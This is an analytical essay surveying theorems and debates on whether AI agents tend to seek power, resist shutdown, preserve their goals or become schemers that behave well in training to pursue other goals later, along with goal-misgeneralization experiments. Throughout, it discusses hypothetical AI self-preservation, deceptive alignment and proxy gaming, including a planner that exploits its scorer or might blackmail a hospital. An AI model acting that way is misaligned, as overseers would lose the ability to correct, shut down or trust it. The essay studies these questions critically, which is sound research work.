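*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It requires only that an agent be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a clumsy robot that usually heads for the room with the larger reward will usually change direction when someone swaps the rewards. The pairing argument requires little more than this property.

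Turner and Tadepalli also strengthen the result about shutdown. They show that avoiding shutdown in the toy example maximizes average reward for at least three-quarters of the relabellings of any reward function, up from at least half in the 2021 version of the original theorem. The new figure matches the opening calculation with k = 3, because the agent can stay forever in four states: shutdown, L1, R1 and R2. The share could be much higher in larger environments. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

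Both papers count reward functions but don't cover how an agent would come to have one. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) narrow the count to goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. They assume the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove it is likely to avoid shutdown.

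A cleaning robot, for example, might never encounter an off switch during training. Goals under which being off is very good and goals under which it is very bad could then fit its training rewards equally well. If the robot could have any of these goals, the situation resembles the choice between the red and green buttons. The theorem is closer to real AI than the earlier ones because it accounts for training ruling out many goals, but its conclusion still depends on how likely each remaining goal is.

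Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had taken a different approach in 2016 by modelling resources directly. As Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, their agent's world consists of separate regions, and the agent decides how to divide its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources used at one step produce new ones at the next. We can learn more about acquiring resources from their model than from counting states, but little about worlds where those rules don't hold.

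### A random agent

Tarsney, a philosopher, wanted a result that assumed less about goals and environments. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. The tree has a finite number of final outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent maximizes expected utility, and each outcome can have any utility from 0 to 1.

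A random agent is one whose utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. First, the distribution favors no outcome over another, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes how probable an assignment of utilities is. Second, every region of possible utility functions has a probability above zero. Third, the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. Tarsney thinks these conditions capture what it means to know nothing about an agent's goals except that it has some.

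He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose a ranking of options puts A above B. If the ranking is weakly convergent, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B. If it is strictly convergent, the agent is more likely to choose A. If it is absolutely convergent, the agent chooses A with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that satisfies the three conditions.

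Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. He gives four definitions of "wider", and the strength of convergence depends on which one we use.

| Definition | When A gives more power than B | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on each of them | Absolute |
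| Permuted inclusion | A would include B's lotteries if some outcomes swapped places | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A would offer B's lotteries and every slight variation if some outcomes swapped places | Strict |

Under inclusion, choosing A can't make the agent worse off, since it can still do anything it could have done after choosing B. Under some utility functions, the lotteries available only after A are better, which makes A the more likely choice overall. Under interiority, every random agent has a reason to choose A, because whatever lottery it would pick after B, it could pick another after A that moves a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

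Permuted inclusion is weaker because the extra lotteries may be useless. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the additional lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

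These results support some of Bostrom's convergent values. Survival gives an agent at least as much power as destruction, because a surviving agent can get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Free information also can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can ignore it.

In real choices, however, gaining one option usually means losing another. An agent that spends 20 weeks earning a second server can't have any results in week 10, so its lotteries don't include all those of an agent that starts work immediately. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority. He compares these conditions to other useful idealizations, such as infinitely repeated games.

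### Why power can't rank every option

Tarsney proves that no measure can give every option a power score such that a random agent is always more likely to choose the option with the higher score.

An example with four outcomes shows the idea behind his proof. Option A lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. If the agent is easy to please and gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and one a utility of 0, it can use A to eliminate the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, but it can get at most 5/6 with B. If it is hard to please and gives one outcome a utility of 1 and three a utility of 0, it can get at most 1/3 with A and 1/2 with B.

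A random agent will probably choose A if nearly all the agents we might encounter are easy to please, and B if nearly all are hard to please. Both situations are compatible with Tarsney's three conditions, so if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we can't say which option it is more likely to choose. Agents value different kinds of power, and we need to know something about their goals to predict which kind they will seek.

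An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could prefer any other position. Perfect control is probably impossible, but small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive.

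How much an agent would risk to gain power depends on how well it expects to do without trying. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to an agent, and a failed attempt to gain it is worth 0. If the agent expects a utility of 0.05 without trying, it should try if its chance of success is above about 5%. The threshold rises to about 51% if it expects 0.5, and to about 96% if it expects 0.95. An agent with an easily satisfied goal might therefore leave people in charge, even though more power would help it slightly.

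Tarsney expects convergence to be much less informative about a world with many powerful agents, where none can get close to absolute power and trying to is dangerous. His results are therefore most useful if one superintelligence can gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which is an assumption about the world rather than the agent's goals.

He also mentions that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, as some people do. This would prevent any instrumental goal from being absolutely convergent, since a strong enough dislike could outweigh any benefit. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to like power for its own sake as to dislike it, so he thinks the weaker forms of convergence might still hold.

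### Randomly drawn desires

The philosopher Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from similar premises in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by assigning a number to every way the world could turn out. He assumes that these numbers all have the same average, that each is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and that they are independent of one another.

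Gallow also lets Sia care about both which outcome she gets and how she gets it. If she most wants to calculate digits of pi, she might not want to stop calculating them while she turns people into computers. He calls this kind of decision a grand-world decision because its possible outcomes include the choices that led to them.

If Sia's desires are random and she faces a single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. Every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world that was better than average is worse than average by the same amount, and vice versa. Whenever one set makes her prefer the first act, its mirror image makes her prefer the second. So she is as likely to prefer an act that gives her fewer resources as one that gives her more.

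When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose the value of each world follows the same bell curve. The expected utility of an act that leads to one certain world is that world's value. An act that leads to one of four equally likely worlds averages four values, so its expected utility varies half as widely. An expected utility that varies more widely is more likely to be the highest of the three, and also more likely to be the lowest. The effect can be modest. In one illustration, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

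When Sia makes a series of choices, she also has a bias towards keeping choices open. Suppose she sees one of ten prizes each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first with probability 1/10 and waits with probability 9/10. This is consistent with the result about two acts, because any two complete plans are equally likely to appeal to her, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

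A similar argument applies to desire preservation. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that she will certainly choose a. She might care about whether she changes as well as what she gets, so there are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible of Bostrom's five convergent values.

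He denies that these biases amount to a tendency to seek power. Sia could leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she can't predict what she would do afterwards. Eliminating humanity might leave her with fewer choices, because people create situations in which she has to make decisions.

Gallow also shows that keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same offer again. Many plans involve playing at least once, but only one takes the safe option immediately, so random desires will usually lead her to play, other things being equal.

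The example depends on the safe option leaving Sia with no further choices. If Sia would face a thousand other choices after taking it, the same bias would favour taking it and staying alive. Real agents are more likely to be in this second position, so the example shows that the bias can work against survival, but not that it usually does.

A bias can also be too small to matter. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow explains that by a bias toward a choice he means only that Sia makes it with a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of choices she has. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say either.

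Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would help an agent from what it would pursue, because the drawbacks of getting something helpful may be too great. Some people reply that a superintelligence would face only minor drawbacks in acquiring resources. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is assuming something about the desires of Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence.

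He also objects to definitions that make power useful automatically. Anything that helps an agent achieve its ends is worth having if the agent can get it without giving anything up, but that alone is no reason to expect a superintelligence to hoard it. Tarsney replies that even simple definitions have consequences. For example, an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the sense of inclusion, and will always accept a small enough risk to gain it in the sense of interiority.

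A bigger difference between Tarsney and Gallow is what they count as an outcome. Tarsney's argument about survival assumes that a living agent could get the same lottery over outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing. But Gallow's hypothetical agent, Sia, might want to be dead or might object to surviving by a particular method, in which case surviving and doing nothing wouldn't be equivalent to dying.

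Gallow is right that we shouldn't rule such desires out, but he also makes a strong assumption, that the values an agent gives to different worlds are unrelated. A paperclip maximizer values two worlds equally if they have the same number of paperclips, however different they are otherwise. If real agents have goals with this sort of pattern, they will mostly care about what they achieve, not how. So although Gallow found no bias towards resources among desires without such patterns, agents with patterned goals may still have one.

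### From the theorems to catastrophe

Arguments about catastrophe need to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems, even if correct, support a different premise. He thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues bear more directly on whether an agent that already had such a catastrophic goal would resist being switched off. This matters if someone suggests that we could just switch a dangerous machine off, but it doesn't show that the machine would be dangerous.

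This description is a little too narrow, because the shutdown result covers most reward functions, including many whose pursuit would harm nobody. But this makes the gap that Thorstad identifies clearer. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve whatever goals it has, and those goals could be harmless, such as saving whales.

An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers but would agree to any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower other agents.

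Thorstad also argues that facts about relabelled goals tell us little about what any particular agent will do. Suppose an agent in the two-room example values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2, R1 and R2 at 1, and everything else at 0. It shuts itself down. Swapping the values of shutdown and R2 gives an agent that enters the right room and stays in R2, but the original agent still acts on its own values and shuts itself down.

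A defender might answer that the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values, so we should expect many agents to have them. Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he gives these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them he values one of the crimes most. This is the same fraction, 3/4, as in the opening calculation with k = 3. But it would be absurd to conclude that he came close to being a criminal. His values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn about morality, not from a random draw among the 24 possibilities, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

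The objection is strong against anyone who treats a share of relabellings as a probability. The count of states is also easy to manipulate. In another example, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with many harmless ones. But we can't infer from his own case that a machine would turn out equally well. He is confident about his values because he knows a lot about how people acquire theirs, and we know much less about how a superintelligence would acquire its goals.

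Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is less vulnerable to this objection because it excludes goals that conflict with the rewards the agent received in training. If training punished robbery often enough, a goal that favoured robbery in those situations wouldn't count. But training may never have tested how the agent values being shut down, and many different values might then fit the rewards. Thorstad would expect an agent with broad training and some capacity for moral learning to be much more likely to end up with some of those values than with others. If it tended to end up with values that favoured accepting shutdown, it could be unlikely to resist shutdown, even if most of the goals that fit its training would lead it to resist.

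## Counting possible goals, and the problem of how to weigh them

Under Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, many goals fit a trained agent's training equally well, but the theorem doesn't determine how likely each one is. Many writers estimate this by counting possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a typical version. On this argument, a superintelligence will have some goal from a vast space of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless training selects strongly for those goals, the superintelligence will probably have some other goal, and everyone will die.

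### Complex and fragile values

Yudkowsky gave the best-known reason for thinking the corner is tiny. In his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", he imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is inside a burning building asks for her to be far away from it. The building explodes and throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and ruling those out would leave other disasters possible. His real wish depends on nearly everything he values, and no short instruction contains all of that.

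In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky adds that losing just one part of human value could ruin the future. Suppose a superintelligence shared all our values except our dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and fill the future with repetitions of it.

Complexity and fragility are separate claims. A large photograph takes millions of bits to specify, but it still looks much the same with a thousand wrong pixels. If human values were like that, a rough copy would be good enough. The case for a tiny target therefore depends on fragility as well as complexity. The repetition example is persuasive largely because the agent in it controls everything and pursues its goal to the limit. People differ widely in what they value, and many could live happily in a future that someone else had designed, so the acceptable region must be larger than one person's exact values.

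A demanding target can still be a likely one. Suppose an acceptable goal has to get 20 features right. If each feature has an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 20 is about one in a million. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 82%. The target is equally complex in both cases, so we can't use its complexity to choose between the two calculations.

### Carlsmith's two arguments

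In his 2023 report "Scheming AIs", Joseph Carlsmith considers how a bad goal might survive training. A machine that openly pursued paperclips would make a terrible assistant, and training would change it because of its low scores. A schemer, however, is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power and pursue some other goal later. If it wants paperclips in the distant future, it might earn the same scores as an honest assistant to stop training from changing its goal. An agent that wanted staples or digits of pi could do the same.

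*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes two arguments that Carlsmith builds on this idea. According to the strict counting argument, an AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer can get high reward with any of a very wide range of goals. There are therefore "more" schemers that get high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

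The more cautious "hazy" counting argument is that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid it. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds this version more compelling, though he admits it is "not especially principled".

Both arguments assume that scheming would work. An agent that cares only about making paperclips today has no use for power next year, and good behaviour in training is pointless if training will change the agent's goal anyway. But even if we count only long-term goals, there are a great many of them.

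The strict argument also depends heavily on its "other things equal" condition. Suppose there are a thousand possible schemers for every possible honest assistant. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. If training is a thousand times more likely to produce a given honest assistant than a given schemer, the chance is 50%. If it is a million times more likely, the chance is about 0.1%.

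### A random chord

The step from "most goals are bad" to "the goal is probably bad" relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works well for dice, but Belrose and Pope point out that people make dice to land on each side equally often, so dice are poor evidence for a general rule.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* explains the difficulty with a classic problem known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw a circle, and inside it a triangle with three equal sides whose corners touch the circle. Then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

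- **Choose the ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner is at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end is on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
- **Choose the distance from the centre at random.** The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. The probability is 1/2.
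- **Choose the midpoint at random.** The midpoint has to be inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

All three methods treat the possibilities equally, but each defines the possibilities differently. The question has a definite answer only once we know how someone will draw the chord.

The same thing happens with goals. If we divide them into those that are safe for humans and those that aren't, indifference gives each group a probability of 50%. If we instead list them by content, with paperclips, staples and pi as separate entries, the safe goals may get almost no probability.

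Giving up the principle completely would be too hasty. If a courier left a parcel at one of the 200 flats in a building and nobody knows which, a probability of about 1/200 for each flat is sensible. Anyone who counted cupboards instead would have to explain why. Flats are a natural unit because couriers deliver to flats, but nobody has found a similarly natural unit for goals.

Tarsney makes the assumption explicit by requiring his random agent to be impartial between outcomes. But this requirement doesn't determine what to list as an outcome, so someone still has to decide that.

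### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad's example of replacing one shutdown state with many harmless ones shows how much the choice of which outcomes to list can matter. Suppose a machine can either stay on and reach one of two outcomes, or shut down. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, it stays on with probability 2/3, by the same counting used for the red and green buttons.

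Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, there are now twelve outcomes, and the agent's favourite is in Dreamland in 10/12 of the rankings. By this count, the agent would now probably choose retirement, whereas before it would probably have resisted, even though we have learned nothing new about what it wants.

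We can get almost any answer by continuing in this way:

| How we list the outcomes | Staying on | Shutdown or Dreamland | Rankings that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two uses of being on | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Two uses of being on, ten dreams | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| A thousand uses of being on, ten dreams | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

Turner and colleagues' theorems have the same feature. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the two rooms, so the theorem that favoured avoiding shutdown now favours entering Dreamland.

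Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two unattractive choices. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them similarly. He has considerable sympathy for this reply, but if it is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, which undermines the original argument too.

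A defender might propose merging outcomes only when agents would value them alike. The ten dreams would become one outcome, while a world full of paperclips and a world full of hospitals would remain separate. That seems reasonable for agents that care about the outside world, but an agent that cared about its own experiences might value counting sheep quite differently from composing music in its head. The proposal therefore works only if a superintelligence's goals would mostly concern the outside world. This is plausible if people build it to do work there, but we can't learn it by counting.

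We can make some comparisons without counting possible goals. For example, Tarsney's result about inclusion holds however we weigh the goals. But Dreamland doesn't include what the two rooms offer, so we can't use that result to settle the choice between Dreamland and the rooms.

### Networks that should have failed

Belrose and Pope apply the strict argument to whether a neural network that has learned its training examples will also do well on new ones, a question that experiments have already answered. A network that only memorized its training examples could give almost any outputs on new ones, and nearly all of those outputs would be wrong. By this argument, there are "more" networks that fail on new examples, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one that fails.

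They use an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits. There are 10,000², or 100 million, possible problems, and each answer could be any of 19,999 sums. That gives 19,999^100,000,000 ways of assigning answers to problems, a number with more than 430 million digits.

The training data contained 992 problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit all of them. A function picked at random from these would get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining problems right. Yet networks trained on this task generalize to problems they haven't seen.

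Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad functions. They rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set, and the resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks were also usually close to the good ones in the space of possible networks. In one demonstration, ordinary training passed many such networks and reached one that was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

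If training selected at random from all the functions that fit the data, wider networks should generalize worse than narrow ones, because they can represent more functions and most of those generalize poorly. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better. Training clearly doesn't select at random, so an argument that assumes it does is unsound.

They go further and put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". The addition example can't support that figure, because discrediting an argument for scheming gives no reason to think scheming is unlikely. Their estimate has to rest on separate claims about what training favours, such as the claim that it is biased against functions whose output changes abruptly after a small change in input.

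The example also tests only whether a network's answers are right. Both an honest assistant and a competent schemer would generalize successfully in this sense, because the schemer would also answer new problems correctly as long as they didn't look like an opportunity to take over.

### Counting programs

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger helped develop a reply, posted as a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, which argues that the essay is wrong to count functions instead of networks or programs. Many different networks can compute the same function, and simple functions correspond to more networks than complicated ones do. If we count networks or programs, we should therefore expect networks to generalize.

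To see why, imagine a network is a computer file of 20,000 bits, and a rule for addition takes up 1,000 of them. The computer ignores the other 19,000 bits, so they can have any values, and 2^19,000 different files add correctly. A file that memorizes 992 unrelated answers needs about 14,200 bits for the answers alone. That leaves at most about 5,800 bits, so there are at most about 2^5,800 such files. The files that add correctly outnumber them by a factor of about 2^13,200.

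This makes counting workable as a method, but most of the possible goals could still be bad. Another commenter imagines a program that includes the words "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory. Many words could follow, such as "AARDVARK" or "ABACUS", and only one of them is "HELPFULNESS". If all of these goals would lead a capable agent to behave well in training, training couldn't select one over another.

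The example assumes that an AI has a separate slot for its goal, which could hold any goal while the rest of the system stayed the same. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that full flexibility is inefficient, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to learn and keep information irrelevant to the goal it actually has.

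Belrose and Pope also question whether a goal is something separate from behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, this would let us count goals without also counting functions, and the comparison with addition would fail. Belrose and Pope reply that talk of goals just describes patterns in behaviour, so behaviour is more fundamental than goals.

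Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a planning system for a hospital. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second program estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. They think the system would be more likely to pick a plan that exploits quirks in the second program, such as one in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, than to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Someone who described the system's goal as avoiding lawsuits might expect the blackmail.

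The example shows that a component with an objective needn't make the whole system pursue that objective cleverly, though the example isn't very reassuring about the patients. It also relies on a scoring program that recognizes only superficial features of past plans. If the program could accurately predict the consequences of new plans, a more powerful search might well find the blackmail.

If we follow Huemer's suggestion, the obvious things to count in a neural network are the possible settings of its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, because its goals and behaviours both depend on them. Developers do set the parameters at random before training, but training then changes them, and nobody knows how many settings would give a large network any particular goal.

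### Weighing goals by simplicity

Counting programs favours simple ones. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed favouring them directly, by giving a program L bits long a weight of 2^(−L). This is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add to at most 1, so we can treat them as probabilities.

Suppose we can specify one goal in 10 bits and another in 20. Simplicity weighting gives the first a weight of 1/1,024 and the second a weight of 1/1,048,576, so the shorter goal is 1,024 times as likely. But 5,000 bad goals of 20 bits each would together have nearly five times the weight of the 10-bit goal, so the number of goals still matters.

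The weights also depend on the language we write the goals in. Suppose that in one programming language, it takes 50 bits to specify the goal of making paperclips and 150 bits to specify the goal of helping people flourish. The paperclip goal then gets 2^100 (about 10^30) times as much weight. A language with a built-in term for human flourishing could reverse the order.

Mathematicians have shown that the lengths of a goal's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose languages differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, because a program can translate one language into the other. This helps with predicting a long series of observations, since enough data will eventually outweigh any fixed difference. It doesn't help much with comparing two goals before the machine exists, because a difference of 100 bits can determine which goal gets more weight.

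Belrose and Pope raise a related problem. If we choose a language that gives short descriptions to the goals training is likely to produce, then "simple" just means "likely", and we need to know the probabilities before we can choose the language. The alternative is to find out empirically what kind of simplicity real training favours.

One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* thinks the choice of language matters less than this suggests. He would bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that an agent whose goal was chosen at random, weighted by length, wouldn't want to spend its time making cartoon cat-girls. That goal would be likely only if the weights contained very specific information. He thinks the same is true of being friendly to humans, so friendly goals will get a tiny share of the weight under almost any weighting.

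The post's author replies that this is "a counting argument about counting arguments". To say that almost all weightings give friendly goals a tiny share, we need a way to weigh the weightings, which raises the original problem again.

He also draws a comparison with biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, he supposes that most would produce blobs of brain and hardly any would produce legs. Yet it isn't very hard to find a selection process that tends to produce legs. We don't know how hard it is to find one that tends to produce machines that won't kill us.

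The cat-girl argument establishes that a process containing no information about human values would be very unlikely to produce a machine that shared them. But developers train AI on human writing and judgements, which contain a lot of that information.

### Would simple goals be good ones?

If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky believes, weighting possible goals by simplicity seems to give those values little weight. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay suggests that the simplest goal might be something like "blackness", which would be disastrous if a superintelligence pursued it without limit.

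But some simple goals aren't dangerous, such as "do nothing" and "shut down as soon as possible." Goals are dangerous when more matter and energy always help achieve them, and these goals can be simple too.

A goal can also refer to human values without listing them. Someone who wants to complete a crossword as its setter intended has a simple goal, even though the solution may be long. Similarly, "do what your users would want" could be a short addition to a system that already understood people in detail. Complexity would then be less of an obstacle than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Fragility might still be an obstacle, because "do what your users say they want" and "do what makes your users give you a high rating" are about equally short, and a superintelligence could satisfy either in ways that users would hate.

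Carlsmith also discusses whether simplicity favours schemers. Almost any long-term goal would motivate a schemer to behave well in training, so its goal could be very simple, while an honest assistant needs a goal that specifies the right behaviour. On the other hand, a schemer has to plan its deception.

Suppose an honest assistant's goal takes 40 bits. A schemer's goal takes 10, but the ability to deceive takes another 50, making 60. The honest assistant gets 2^20 times as much weight, or about a million. But suppose both systems are capable enough to plan a deception. The 50 bits then count equally for both, and the schemer gets 2^30 times as much weight, or about a billion. One reply to Belrose and Pope makes essentially this point, that if we are asking about powerful AI, we have already assumed it has these abilities.

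The same reply mentions a different measure, which favours programs that need less computation to run. It would give schemers less weight, because they have to keep track of both the truth and the story they are telling. The commenter suspects the effect would be tiny. Nobody has shown how to balance computation against simplicity, and that balance could decide which kind of agent gets more weight.

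### Which versions survive

The strict argument fails as it stands because it assumes that training is about equally likely to produce each goal that earns high reward, and nobody has given a good reason to believe that. Counting parameter settings instead would give the argument a better basis, but we would then have to know how many settings correspond to each kind of goal and whether training tends to find the kinds with more settings.

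The hazy argument is harder to dismiss because it rests only on the premise that we don't know of anything in training that strongly disfavours schemers. It gives a reason to take the possibility of schemers seriously but doesn't establish whether the probability is 5% or 95%, and it would lose its force if we had good evidence about training.

A conditional version of Yudkowsky's argument still holds. If training supplies too little information about human values, a superintelligence probably won't share them. Training might also supply enough information for the machine to understand those values without making it care about them. Anyone who concludes that disaster is likely has to show that training would fail in one of these two ways. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods like today's would produce AI with preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects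 that they offer no theory that data could prove wrong.

Some people conclude that we shouldn't put a probability on any of this. The commenter with the cat-girl example replies with a bet. Suppose you could observe a separate reality in which people build superintelligence. You win a billion dollars if it doesn't kill everyone there and pay one cent if it does. If you would take the bet, he says, you have an implied probability. He is right, but the bet has positive expected winnings if the chance of survival is above about one in 100 billion, so accepting it shows only that you think the chance is higher than that.

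He also gives his own figures, which he describes as the first numbers that came into his head. He puts the chance that a random neural network with superhuman intelligence would be friendly at one in 10^9,999. He raises it to perhaps 20% for a system built on a network already trained on general data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. His assumptions about training account for nearly all of the increase.

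## Which goals training is likely to produce

Training rules out many goals because they would have led to bad answers, but several goals can fit the training data equally well. For example, an assistant that wants to help people and one that wants high ratings might give the same answer to every question in training. The goal a system acquires then depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

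Nobody can reliably predict this bias for a large network, but researchers can observe its effects in small systems. They train a system on a task where pursuing any of several goals would lead to success, then change the task so that those goals would lead to different behavior.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to steer a mouse through a maze on a computer screen. The network earned a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The layout of the maze kept changing, but during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the network could still steer the mouse through unfamiliar mazes, but it went to the top right corner instead of to the cheese.

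In training, the network would have earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the cheese or to go to the top right corner. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) adds a third goal that would have earned it too, getting the cheese if it is in the top right corner and avoiding it everywhere else. The rewards alone therefore can't explain why the network learned to head for the corner.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues a proxy goal, one that went together with high reward in training and comes apart from it elsewhere. To define it precisely, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. On one explanation, the agent was pursuing some reward function R. On the other, it was a mere device following a fixed rule. The probability of the path on the first explanation is

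p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

Here η(R) is the probability we gave to R before seeing the path, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path. The sum covers every reward function under consideration, and a similar sum over devices gives p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent(τ) is greater on average than p_device(τ). A mouse that bumped into walls at random would also earn little reward, but a device would explain its path better, so its failure would not be goal misgeneralization.

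We can use the same formula to compare goals. Suppose we start by thinking that the mouse is equally likely to be seeking the corner or the cheese. If a mouse seeking the corner would take the observed path with probability 0.2, and one seeking the cheese would take it with probability 0.002, the corner is now 100 times as likely as the cheese to be the goal. But the answer depends on which goals we listed and how likely we thought each one was at the start. Counting arguments have the same problem.

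### More variety, and the right kind

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a video game earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The training levels varied a great deal in layout, but none of them showed whether the reward was for reaching the coin or the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

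The problem was harder to fix in the maze. As the researchers enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, the mouse got better at finding it elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Longer training episodes can also help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that collect apples and can pick up shields to protect themselves from attacking monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer games, even though the monsters were often all dead by then. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

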